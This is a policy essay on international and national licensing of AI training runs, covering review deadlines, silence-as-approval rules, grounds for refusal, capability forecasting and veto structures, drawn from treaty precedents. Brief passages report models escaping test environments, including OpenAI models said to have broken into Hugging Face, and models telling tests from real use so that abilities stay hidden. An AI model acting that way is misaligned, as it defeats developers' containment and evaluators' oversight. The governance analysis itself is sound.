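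Someone has to assign the tier before the model exists, which requires the kind of forecast that Scher and colleagues use FLOP to avoid. A developer that wants to escape review has an incentive to predict that its model will be mediocre. Aguirre's plan partly addresses this through hardware. Chips in any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, roughly 1,000 H100s at full speed, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. A developer that had guessed too low could lose that permission partway through the run. An international agency would receive reports of the computation performed and agree on limits with member governments, but each country would still decide whether to approve a particular safety plan.

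*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would require a developer to get a training licence from a national regulator for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, with no other criterion for who must apply. To get the licence, the developer would have to present a risk-reduction plan that matches the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, including procedures for shutting down a system that poses an unacceptable risk. The proposal does not specify whether a licence covers a single run or everything the developer trains.

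Operators of data centres that exceed 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s at full speed, would also need a licence. They would have to track their hardware and know their customers, which should make it hard for an unlicensed developer to rent chips. Under ControlAI's proposal, approval would be automatic only for products built on a licensed model without significantly increasing its capabilities.

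*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the most gradual of these designs, in which notification turns into approval as AI becomes more capable. Companies would first notify their government of planned frontier training runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting). The assessment would cover the capabilities and risks the company expects, its information security and its testing plans. Eventually each run would need regulatory approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national regulatory systems, and countries without a certified one could not import advanced chips.

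### Asking permission under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments have previously agreed to seek an international body's permission in a narrower setting. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to close and then destroy their former chemical weapons plants. In exceptional cases of compelling need, a country may ask permission to convert a plant to peaceful production instead.

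A country that wants to convert a chemical weapons plant to peaceful use sends a justification and a conversion plan to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects the site. The organisation's Executive Council makes a recommendation, and the conference of all member countries decides and sets conditions. The country has no permission until the conference grants it, and a plant that was not already in peaceful use must stay shut in the meantime. Once converted, the plant must be no easier to turn back to weapons production than an ordinary chemical factory, and inspectors keep returning to check.

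Scher and colleagues mention the 97 production facilities declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for declaring and inspecting data centres. Member countries destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23, several of which were in Russia. Libya joined in 2004 and received permission to turn a former weapons plant at Rabta into a pharmaceutical factory. The convention's deadline for conversions had already passed, so the other members had to change it.

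So a major military power has submitted its own industrial sites to a collective decision. But the applicants were asking to be excused from a duty to destroy their plants, and would have lost them if they had not asked. An AI developer below the cap wants to do something that is legal today. The conversions are more like exceptions to the MIRI draft's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, since that training is also forbidden unless the international body allows it. Twenty-three conversions over many years is also a light caseload compared with what a treaty on training runs might produce.

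### Why decide before training

A company loses the least if a reviewer refuses approval before training begins, when it loses only its planning work and has to find another use for its chips. The loss then grows with each day of training. If a reviewer rejected the finished model from the run on 20,000 H100s described earlier, the company would have to write off about 28 million chip-hours. Its government might be just as reluctant to see the investment wasted. A reviewer who has to decide late therefore faces more pressure to approve.

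Early review also lets a regulator require better security before a model's parameters exist and can be stolen. RAND, a US research organisation, has defined five levels of protection for parameters. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met the third level, which should probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees but not the most capable states. A regulator with the power to approve runs could require a company to meet a higher level before starting one.

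A model can also cause harm during development, so a rule that applied only when a company releases a model could come too late. In reinforcement learning a model takes actions, which may include running code, and a capable model might escape its enclosure before its developer has fully tested it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so from a test environment. ControlAI would prohibit systems that can break out of their designated environment.

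Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, so it makes sense to brake early. The comparison supports a cap on training better than it supports case-by-case approval, because a regulator reviewing a training run would know no better than the developer where the danger begins.

How much prior approval adds depends on what reviewers can learn from an application. Belfield would place the burden of proof on the developer, so a run could not go ahead unless regulators were assured that its risks were low. But if capabilities are as hard to predict as Scher and colleagues believe, no application can show that a new frontier model will be harmless. Reviewers could still judge the security of the site, the training methods and the plans for testing. Beyond that, they would have to either refuse almost every application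 or rely on guesses about what the model could do.

### The queue for approval

Critics can object that prior approval makes the reviewer a bottleneck, but Belfield has a good answer for rules that apply only at the frontier. Governments could concentrate on five to ten companies, each doing one or two frontier runs a year, so regulators worldwide would receive perhaps five to twenty applications annually. Companies already assess the risks during the long preparation for these runs, and Belfield argues that sharing the assessment with a government would not add much work.

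The MIRI draft requires approval starting at 10²² FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the 10²⁶ that Belfield treats as the frontier, so the answer does not carry over to it. Sixteen H100s can complete a 10²² FLOP run in about a week, and MIRI describes that many as roughly what a well-funded university lab has. A lab with slightly more hardware that trained one model after another could need about fifty approvals a year, each from the inspectors of two countries. A few hundred such labs would submit well over ten thousand applications a year.

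The draft eases the burden of prior approval somewhat. State Parties must gather their larger clusters into a limited number of facilities, so inspectors could be stationed there instead of travelling to each run. The technical body can agree in advance to small changes in a training procedure, so the developer doesn't have to apply again, and it can give harmless categories of work a presumption of approval. If the queue of applications still grew too long, the body could propose a higher threshold.

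None of this guarantees a quick answer, and how much a delay matters depends on the proposal. Scher and colleagues want to halt the advance of general AI, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing models, so a long queue would inconvenience researchers without threatening the treaty's purpose. Belfield wants frontier development to continue under supervision and warns against rules that needlessly slow low-risk runs. A regulator in that system would need enough staff to keep up, or its delays would become an unannounced limit on AI development.

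### A rival's signature

The other common objection is that no great power will let a foreign government decide what its companies may train. Under the MIRI draft, a Chinese inspector in an American data centre could read all the code for a medium-sized run and refuse to approve it. The draft has a procedure for disputes, but the council that rules on them acts by consensus, so China could block a ruling against its own inspector. Brazil would be in a weaker position still, because either the United States or China could stop a Brazilian company's run, while Brazil would have no say over theirs.

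Supporters can reply that each of the two leading powers gets the same veto over its rival in exchange. Other countries have an incentive to join because, under the draft, only treaty members may own or operate the more powerful AI chips. Scher and colleagues also leave membership of the council open to negotiation, and accept that militarily or economically powerful countries will join only if the agreement serves their interests.

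MIRI concedes that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. But it argues that political will often seems absent until a crisis or a surge of public concern creates it, and it proposes reaching the treaty in stages. The two countries would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would open secure channels between officials and notify each other before major training runs. They would negotiate verifiable limits, and test ways of checking them, only after that. Even mutual notification would go further than the dialogue the two countries' presidents agreed to continue in September 2026.

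A treaty could avoid the foreign veto by leaving approval to national regulators, as Aguirre, ControlAI and Belfield propose. Other countries would then have to trust a regulator to refuse a run its own government wants. *Local detours on a narrow path*, which critiques Miotti and colleagues' plan, identifies the regulators' independence from politics as one of that plan's assumptions. Belfield's international agency could withdraw certification from a regulator that approved everything, and the country would lose its access to imported chips. That threat would worry most governments, but it would worry the United States less because an American company, Nvidia, designs most of the world's AI chips.

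## Review deadlines and what silence means

If the treaty sets no deadline for review, a reviewer with a veto over training runs can block one by leaving the application unanswered, without using the veto or giving reasons. A deadline helps only if the treaty also specifies what happens if it passes without a decision, and existing treaties have opposite rules on this.

### The parts of a review clock

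If the review deadline runs from the date of filing, a developer can submit a nearly empty form and wait for the time to run out. Starting it only once the filing is complete prevents this, but the reviewer can then delay the start by asking for one more document. The European Commission's deadline for reviewing a merger runs from a complete notification, and companies often spend months discussing drafts with officials before they file, which doesn't count toward the deadline. A treaty could limit such delays by giving the international body, say, five days to list what is missing, after which the filing would count as complete.

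The rules for pausing or restarting a review matter as much as its nominal length. Suppose a company files on 1 February for a thirty-day review, the reviewers send a question on 26 February, and the company takes twelve days to answer. The deadline moves from 3 March to 15 March if the clock pauses for those twelve days, or to 9 April if it restarts from zero when the answer arrives. Drafters also have to decide who can extend the period, by how much and how often.

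The last part of the clock is the result when it runs out. Thirty days can do four different jobs:

| Use of the 30 days | What the treaty requires | The body objects on 20 February | Nobody answers by 3 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company announces the run 30 days ahead | The run can go ahead | The run can go ahead |
| Waiting period | The company may not start before 3 March | The run can start on 3 March unless a government stops it | The run can start, but nobody has approved it |
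| Tacit approval | The body must refuse by 3 March or lose the chance | The run is unlawful | The company has permission |
| Explicit approval | The body should answer by 3 March | The run is unlawful | The company may not start |

If the company starts on 25 February, it has filed late under the notice rule, but the run is otherwise lawful. Under a waiting period, the run itself breaks the treaty. Merger control uses both waiting periods and tacit approval, which differ in their effect once the deadline has passed.

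### Thirty days, then a longer look

In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and usually wait thirty days before closing the deal. If either agency wants to investigate further, it issues a "second request" for documents before the thirty days end. The companies must then wait until thirty days after both companies have complied, and complying often takes months. The agencies issue second requests for only about 2% or 3% of reported deals.

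When the waiting period runs out, the companies may complete the merger. But by law, the agencies' failure to act does not prevent a later lawsuit. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued over the purchase in 2020 and lost at trial in 2025. EU merger review also has two phases, normally 25 working days and then 90, with possible extensions. But if the Commission misses its deadline, EU law treats the merger as approved.

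The two-phase design suits a reviewer with many harmless applications and a few difficult ones. Under the MIRI draft, reviewers could receive ten thousand applications a year. If they opened a second phase for the same share of training runs as the US agencies do for mergers, they would conduct 200 to 300 long reviews and could clear the rest within a month. Nobody knows whether the share of troubling runs would be that low.

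The American option of suing later is less useful for AI. A court can order a company to sell a business it bought years ago, but it cannot recall a model once other people have copied its parameters. A treaty that relied on a waiting period would therefore need a power to stop a training run soon after the period ended.

### Silence as refusal

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* governs trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. Before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment, the importing country must be notified and decide whether to let it in. Article 10 gives the country 270 days to approve the import, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the period. Days spent waiting for information do not count, and an extension must be for a "defined period of time". If the country misses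 the deadline, its silence does not imply consent.

The protocol has an exception. The importing country can tell the exporter in writing at the outset that a shipment may proceed after at least ninety days without further written consent. Silence counts as consent only for a shipment the country has cleared this way. Under EU law, if the importing country has not replied after 270 days, the exporter sends a reminder, which gives the country another sixty days. If there is still no answer, the first shipment may not proceed.

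Treating silence as refusal protects countries with few scientists, since they lose nothing if their reviews run late. It also suits a rule that lets each country decide what enters its own territory, but an international AI body would be deciding what happens inside a country's borders on behalf of others. If silence meant no, an inspector from a rival country could block a run by doing nothing, and the applicant would have no stated reasons to contest. The Cartagena Protocol requires reasons for every decision except unconditional consent, but a country can avoid giving them by not making a decision.

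### Silence as approval, after an expert has said yes

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A company sponsored by a state submits a "plan of work", which the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission examines first. If the Commission recommends approval, the plan goes to the Authority's 36-member Council. Under the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, which changed the seabed rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the plan counts as approved if the Council takes no decision within a set period, normally sixty days unless the Council chooses a longer one.

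The Council also cannot easily refuse a plan that the Commission supports, because refusal takes two-thirds of the members voting, plus a majority in each of four groups of states. Three of those groups have only four members each, so two states in one of them can prevent refusal even if every other member opposes the plan. If the Commission recommends refusal or makes no recommendation, the sixty-day rule does not apply, and the Council must vote to approve the plan for it to go ahead.

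The seabed deadline therefore starts only after experts have examined and supported the plan. If governments then fail to act, the plan is approved, but this can happen only to a plan that experts have supported. The thirty-day clause in the book draft lacks this protection because it counts from the filing, so a run could be approved before anyone at the agency had looked at it. An AI treaty could borrow the seabed sequence by requiring a written technical recommendation first and applying tacit approval only to the governments' decision.

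### Nauru's two-year deadline

The 1994 agreement sets another deadline, for writing the rules of commercial mining. If a state whose company intends to apply asks the Council to finish the regulations, the Council must do so within two years. If it fails and an application is pending, the Council "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan. Governments and lawyers have argued over this phrase, in which "consider" suggests that the Council has a choice and "approve" suggests that it doesn't.

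It began to matter in June 2021, when Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, invoked the rule for a company it sponsors, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI). Even the start date was uncertain. Nauru's letter (2021) gave 30 June as the operative date, but later accounts, including *Two-year countdown for deep seabed mining* (2022), use 9 July.

The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without regulations. Nauru called this a direct breach of the agreement in its statement to the Council that month (2023). The Research Institute for Sustainability's *A "Deadline" Expires* explains that companies could now apply to mine without regulations in place. But NORI had no application pending, so the Council did not have to decide whether it was bound to approve one. That July, the Council adopted a decision on how to apply the two-year rule, according to the International Institute for Sustainable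 Development (IISD). It also took the position that commercial mining should not begin without regulations, and aimed to finish them in 2025.

It missed that target too. When the Council met again in July 2026, it delayed the rules and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reported that the Authority's annual session ended without agreement on the rules. NORI and another contractor have taken the Authority to an international tribunal. These are the first contentious proceedings to reach the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

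In 2025 NORI's parent company also applied for a mining permit from the United States, which has never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) describes how the US government has since begun to license commercial mining of the Pacific seabed under its own law. Delay at the Authority gave the company a strong argument for going elsewhere, but it was not the only reason for this, since the US government wants the metals.

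The two-year rule was meant to stop governments from blocking mining by never finishing the regulations. It failed partly because it set a deadline for a negotiation among states, which nobody can force to conclude, and partly because the fallback was ambiguous. Both AI drafts leave important details to unwritten annexes. Neither draft specifies whether a developer may train if the treaty comes into force before the monitoring annex does. A clause as vague as the seabed one would lead to the same dispute.

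### A limit on how long others can delay

Under the Antarctic system, other countries can delay a project for a time but cannot refuse it. A country planning something with more than a minor or transitory impact, such as a new research station, must write a draft environmental evaluation. Under *Annex I to the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, the other parties have ninety days to comment. An expert committee must receive the draft at least 120 days before the next meeting of the treaty's decision-making states, who normally meet once a year. The country may not make its final decision until that meeting has had a chance to consider the draft.

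No project has to wait more than fifteen months for this review. Without that limit, a country that circulates its draft 119 days before a meeting, and so misses the cut-off, might have to wait almost sixteen months for the next one if the meetings are exactly a year apart. The limit shortens that wait slightly. The country must then publish a final evaluation that addresses the comments, at least sixty days before work begins.

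For AI, the useful part is the cap, which prevents a consultation from turning into an unofficial veto. But fifteen months is far too long. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, the compute needed would drop about fourfold in fifteen months, and a design could easily be outdated before its review ended.

The annex also applies tacit approval to changes in its own text. An amendment adopted at a meeting normally takes effect a year later unless a decision-making state asks for more time or objects. Scher and colleagues' draft does the reverse for emergency changes to FLOP thresholds, which lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. If the head of the technical body lowered a threshold because of a new danger and the United States and China could not agree, the higher threshold would return, which favours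 the developer even though the draft otherwise favours caution.

### Thirty days with unlimited extensions

Under the book draft, published on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, thirty days of silence count as approval, but the agency can extend the period as often as it likes.

If the agency asks for another thirty days each time, the Brazilian company's deadline moves from 3 March to 2 April, then 2 May, then 1 June. Those three requests delay a three-week run by three months, and the agency could make a fourth. The company is guaranteed a reply within thirty days, but that reply may only be another extension.

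Only Brazil can appeal to the agency's director or its council, so the company needs its government's help. The draft doesn't define "excessive", set a deadline for the appeal or allow the run to start while the appeal is pending. It also leaves open whether a request for documents on day 29 counts as a response. If it does, the agency may not need the extension.

The clause is also weak when the agency misses a problem in the application. Suppose nobody reads the filing before the run lawfully starts on 3 March, and the next day an agency engineer finds a worrying training method in it. The agency can order a pause if monitoring shows dangerous capabilities or behaviour, but the draft gives it no clear power to act on something it should have noticed in the application. It might have to wait for the model to show signs of danger.

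A short addition to the clause would fix much of this. It could allow the agency one extension of up to sixty days, with written reasons, and let it withdraw an approval that arose by silence. Brazil would then know to expect an answer by 2 May at the latest. The drafters would still have to decide whether silence on that day meant approval or refusal. Approval would keep pressure on the agency to answer, while refusal would make the deadline little more than a target unless someone could enforce it.

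### Drugs approved just before the deadline

A deadline may also affect the quality of decisions. Much of the evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must explicitly approve a new drug before a company can sell it. In 1992 Congress allowed the agency to charge drug companies fees, and the agency promised faster reviews in return. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. If it misses a deadline, the drug is not automatically approved, but the delay damages the agency's record with Congress and the companies that pay its fees.

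In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They found that 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline, and 3% of the others, later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label.

The FDA could not reproduce the results and pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter corrected them and published new figures for 1993 to 2005, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few misclassified cases could change the result. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black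 box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many as well.

Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's revised data fell into that group, so the two sides seem to have sorted the same approvals differently. But Throckmorton's remark supports the study's less controversial finding, that approvals bunch up before deadlines.

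Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) and again found both the bunching and the safety problems. They suggest that hurried reviewers cut short the final discussions about warnings and risk management. They add that an agency might accept this trade-off because everyone can see a missed deadline at once, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

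Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis still contained errors and left out other plausible explanations. With cleaned data and more controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had an interest in the answer, but the objection is serious. A difficult drug may take reviewers until the last week and also cause safety problems later, even if the deadline does no harm, so the effect of deadlines on safety remains disputed.

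Reviewers may also rush when no formal deadline is near. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examined drug approvals in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea. Almost 19% came in December, more than double the average for other months, and approvals also surged at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported adverse effects, including deaths, even after the researchers controlled for the type of disease and other factors. Formal review targets differ between countries and would not produce this pattern, so the researchers think officials were hurrying to finish pending work. Leaving review deadlines out of an AI treaty would therefore not prevent rushed reviews, especially if governments judged inspectors by the number of applications they completed.

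The drug regulators erred towards approval, perhaps because companies and patients were pressing for new medicines. AI inspectors might err towards refusal. A Chinese inspector unsure about an American run on day 29 would probably get into more trouble at home for approving it than for refusing it. Under the book draft, the agency doesn't have to risk either error, since it can extend the review again with almost no downside for itself.

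### What a deadline buys and what it risks

With a firm deadline, a company knows the date by which it will have an answer and can book its chips accordingly. Its government can cite that date when complaining about delay, and the treaty body can cite missed deadlines when arguing for more staff. These benefits come from the duty to answer, so they don't require treating silence as approval.

Tacit approval penalizes a late reviewer more heavily, but the public bears much of that penalty if a dangerous run goes ahead. It also gives developers a reason to swamp the reviewer. A company with one doubtful run could file it alongside forty harmless ones and hope that the deadline arrived before anyone read it closely. Under explicit approval, the same filings would delay all forty-one of the company's runs.

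Legislators have other ways to make a slow authority act. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* lists several that the US Congress can use, from non-binding time frames to hard deadlines with penalties. People harmed by a delay can also sue to compel an action that the law requires, and a court can order an overdue decision without requiring approval. An AI treaty could give a dispute panel the same power, with perhaps ten days to use it. If an application for a large run went unanswered, the panel would then order the authority to decide, and the run would not start without review.

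For smaller runs, where a mistake is likely to do less damage, tacit approval may be worth the risk if a technical reviewer has read the file first. Cohen and colleagues also suggest a "holding tank" for busy periods, in which some hurried approvals get another review before they become final. For a training run, that second review could take place at an early checkpoint, before the run has used most of its compute.

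## Grounds for refusal and who decides

A body that can refuse training runs needs to know which facts justify a refusal, and some of those facts don't exist until training is under way. Article IV of the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, names three grounds: the run exceeds the cap, it uses a technique missing from an approved list, or reviewers did not get enough access to the training data. But the article also lets American and Chinese inspectors withhold approval without giving a reason, so in practice they can refuse on any ground. National licensing proposals would also allow refusal for weak security or an inadequate safety case. Drafters could also include past violations, or a forecast that the model will be dangerous.

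### The evidence for each ground

| Ground | Evidence available before training | How reviewers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Size above the cap | Planned parameters, training text, chips and dates | Arithmetic |
| Unapproved technique | The training code and the list of approved techniques | Comparison, with judgement about variants |
| Missing access to data or code | A log of what reviewers asked for and saw | Comparison, if the treaty defines enough access |
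| Past violations | Earlier findings against the developer | Comparison, if the treaty defines which findings count |
| Weak security | Site inspection and trial attacks | Partly a checklist, partly judgement |
| No adequate safety case | The developer's written argument and test plans | Judgement |
| Predicted dangerous capabilities | Results from smaller models | Judgement |

Size is the easiest ground to check. An inspector, or anyone who disputes the result, can recalculate the Brazilian company's 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP from the planned number of parameters and amount of training text.

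The MIRI draft permits refusal if staff lack "sufficient" access to the data and lets them decide what is sufficient. A treaty could narrow this discretion by letting reviewers choose a fixed number of files at random and giving the company a day to open each one. The log would then record whether the company complied.

Past violations need similar rules. Drafters would have to decide how long a violation counts against a company, whether it counts against the company's subsidiaries, and who has to confirm it. If an accusation were enough, a rival government could block the company's training runs by making one.

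An inspector checking security can confirm that a site has isolated its network and restricted who can copy the model's parameters. Experts can only give an opinion on whether those measures would stop a capable foreign intelligence service.

A safety case relies even more on opinion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that an ideal agreement might make development conditional on international approval of a safety case. It uses compute thresholds instead because AI safety is not yet understood well enough. Before training, a developer can describe how it will contain the model, what it will test and when it will stop. But to argue that these plans are adequate, it has to predict what the model will be able to do.

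### Predicting what a model will do

A language model learns by guessing the next token in a text, and its loss measures how wrong the guesses are on average. Developers can predict loss well because it falls smoothly as compute grows. They can train several small models, plot their losses and extend the curve, called a scaling law, to a larger model.

A reviewer, however, wants to know whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, and the model's loss doesn't measure that. MIRI makes this point when explaining its thresholds and adds that scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, though both are improving rapidly.

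The most encouraging recent result leaves loss out of the calculation. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted test scores directly from training compute. They ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a formula to twelve common tests:

−log Q = A / C^α

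Here Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly (adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests), C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. Suppose models score 30% at 10²¹ FLOP and 45% at 10²². Those two results fix the constants, and the formula then predicts 59% at 10²³.

The researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on a test of school mathematics. The largest model took about 4 × 10²² FLOP, within the range where the MIRI draft requires approval. The 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP run on 20,000 H100s is more than a thousand times larger.

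Forecasts become less reliable as the gap between the trial models and the planned model grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts on one benchmark were useful only if the largest trial model had at least about a hundredth of the planned model's compute. For the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP run, that trial would be about as large as the Brazilian company's entire run. The range is even shorter for abilities that appear suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes a method that predicts whether such an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

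Performance on many tasks also doesn't follow a predictable trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, it got worse, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. Performance on one common-sense quiz followed a clear trend in one study but not in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

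These findings are compatible with the Apple results. Krajewski and colleagues kept their training recipe largely fixed and left out of their fits any model that scored less than five points above chance. That is sensible for forecasting ordinary test scores, but it excludes the case that worries a safety reviewer most, in which every small model fails completely at designing a pathogen and there is no curve to extend.

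A new design makes forecasting harder still. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) says that most methods need either test scores from many other models or a family of models trained at different sizes. A developer with a new architecture or only one run may have neither.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training can make models with similar compute perform very differently. Even a perfect forecast of the model at the end of pre-training would therefore be incomplete. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) calls for more research into how additions such as better tools or more computing time per answer affect a system's ability to cross dangerous thresholds.

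The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, says that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. The recent research qualifies but doesn't overturn the view of Scher and colleagues that nobody can predict new capabilities with confidence. Reviewers could probably forecast ordinary test scores for a medium-sized model trained by a known method. None of these studies shows that reviewers could forecast a dangerous ability that every smaller model lacks.

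### A list of permitted techniques

The MIRI draft would keep training methods fixed to reduce the need for forecasts. Under Article IV, any run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist maintained by the treaty's technical body. This restriction applies to methods such as model architectures, optimisers (the procedures that adjust the parameters), data preparation and reinforcement learning algorithms, but not to prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

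Suppose the Brazilian company plans to use a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with a common optimiser. Inspectors check each component of the training code against the list. If they find an unlisted reinforcement learning method, they can refuse the run or tell the company to replace the method, without having to predict what it would do.

The list also makes comparisons with older models more informative. If a run uses only old methods, reviewers can look at models of similar size that developers have already trained with those methods. Scher and colleagues write that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if progress in algorithms and data really stopped.

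A single invention could otherwise undermine the size limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2. An unlisted invention with the same effect could let a run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP perform as well as an above-cap run of 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that used older methods.

Reviewers would still have to judge when an adjusted optimiser becomes a new one, since developers constantly adjust existing methods. Permitted methods might also combine in unexpected ways, and even a modest-sized model could be dangerous if it used them to learn from a large collection of virology experiments. MIRI accepts that it is gambling on old methods being too weak to produce superintelligence below the cap.

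The technical body can add techniques to the list, but the United States or China can veto its decisions. A deadlock would leave the list unchanged. That suits a treaty meant to halt progress, but not Belfield's or Aguirre's proposals, which allow some frontier development, because new models often depend on new methods.

### Approval in stages

A treaty could also let a run begin but require new permission at set checkpoints. Reviewers would test a partly trained model instead of relying only on forecasts. The MIRI draft comes close to this by letting the technical body request checkpoints and pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. But under that draft, an approved run continues unless the body intervenes, rather than stopping at each checkpoint until the body permits it to go on.

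The stages could be spaced according to how far ahead reviewers trust the forecasts. If they trust a forecast only up to four times the compute already used, each approval would cover at most a fourfold increase. The 58-day run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then stop for tests at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on day four, and again at 1.25 × 10²⁵, on day fifteen. Because the early stages would come quickly, reviewers would need their tests ready before training began.

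Evidence from the training run improves forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a forecasting model that uses a language model's scores from earlier in training. The forecasting model's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard scaling law.

Signals inside a model may give even earlier warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied very small language models learning to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. An internal component that attends to the previous token formed before this ability did. In 30 models with identical settings, the time the component formed predicted when the ability would appear, typically about 15% of the training run in advance. In a 58-day run, that would be almost nine days' warning.

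Howe then tried to make the method fail by using an artificial language in which the same component was useful for another purpose. The component formed in all ten models that could not develop the ability, so every warning was false. Adding a second signal removed the false alarms. The method therefore requires a good understanding of how a particular ability develops, and Howe claims success only for small models and abilities with known precursors. A treaty body would need comparable knowledge of how skills such as hacking develop in models many thousands of times larger.

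Checkpoint tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. A model that hasn't gone through post-training may seem less capable than it will be, so reviewers would have to give each checkpoint further training before testing it, or add another stage after pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities.

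If rival governments rely on the results, they also need proof that the developer submitted the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using protected areas of a chip to confirm that the tested parameters match those in training, although existing chips may not be able to resist a determined state.

### Who can refuse a run

Even with good evidence, someone has to decide whether to refuse a training run. Voting rules differ in who can block a harmless run and who can allow a dangerous one.

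| Decision rule | Who can stop a harmless run | Who can let a dangerous run through |
|---|---|---|
| Two rival inspectors must both approve | Either state | Both states together |
| All 15 council members must approve | Any member | All 15 together |
| Eight of 15 members must approve | Eight members who withhold support | Any eight members |
| Technical staff decide, and only a unanimous council can overrule them | The staff | The staff, if even one council member supports them |
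| Technical staff decide, with appeal to an independent panel | The staff, if the panel agrees | The staff, if nobody appeals or the panel agrees |

If every member has a veto, a council can block many harmless runs even if each member rarely refuses one. Suppose each member has an independent 5% chance of refusing a harmless run for reasons of its own. A council of two would then block about 10% of harmless runs, and a council of fifteen would block 54%. Scher and colleagues limit the problem by starting with a council of two, but every new member with a veto would make refusals more likely.

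A majority vote prevents one country from blocking a run, but it can override the only country with good evidence of danger. Members might also trade their votes for favours in other negotiations. The treaty would need to state whether a majority is required to approve a run or to refuse it, because a tied or poorly attended vote would otherwise have no clear result.

The World Trade Organization makes its dispute panels' rulings hard to veto. A ruling takes effect unless a party appeals or all members agree to reject it, and the winning country is unlikely to agree. If an AI treaty treated staff approvals the same way, China alone could not block an American run that the staff had approved. But the United States could protect such a run even if every other country considered it dangerous.

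Under the MIRI draft, the technical staff have little independence from the two governments. Each council member can veto the staff's decisions, and the council appoints and can recall their director. An inspector's appeal to the technical body would therefore achieve little if the inspector's own government could veto the outcome.

### A refusal for commercial advantage

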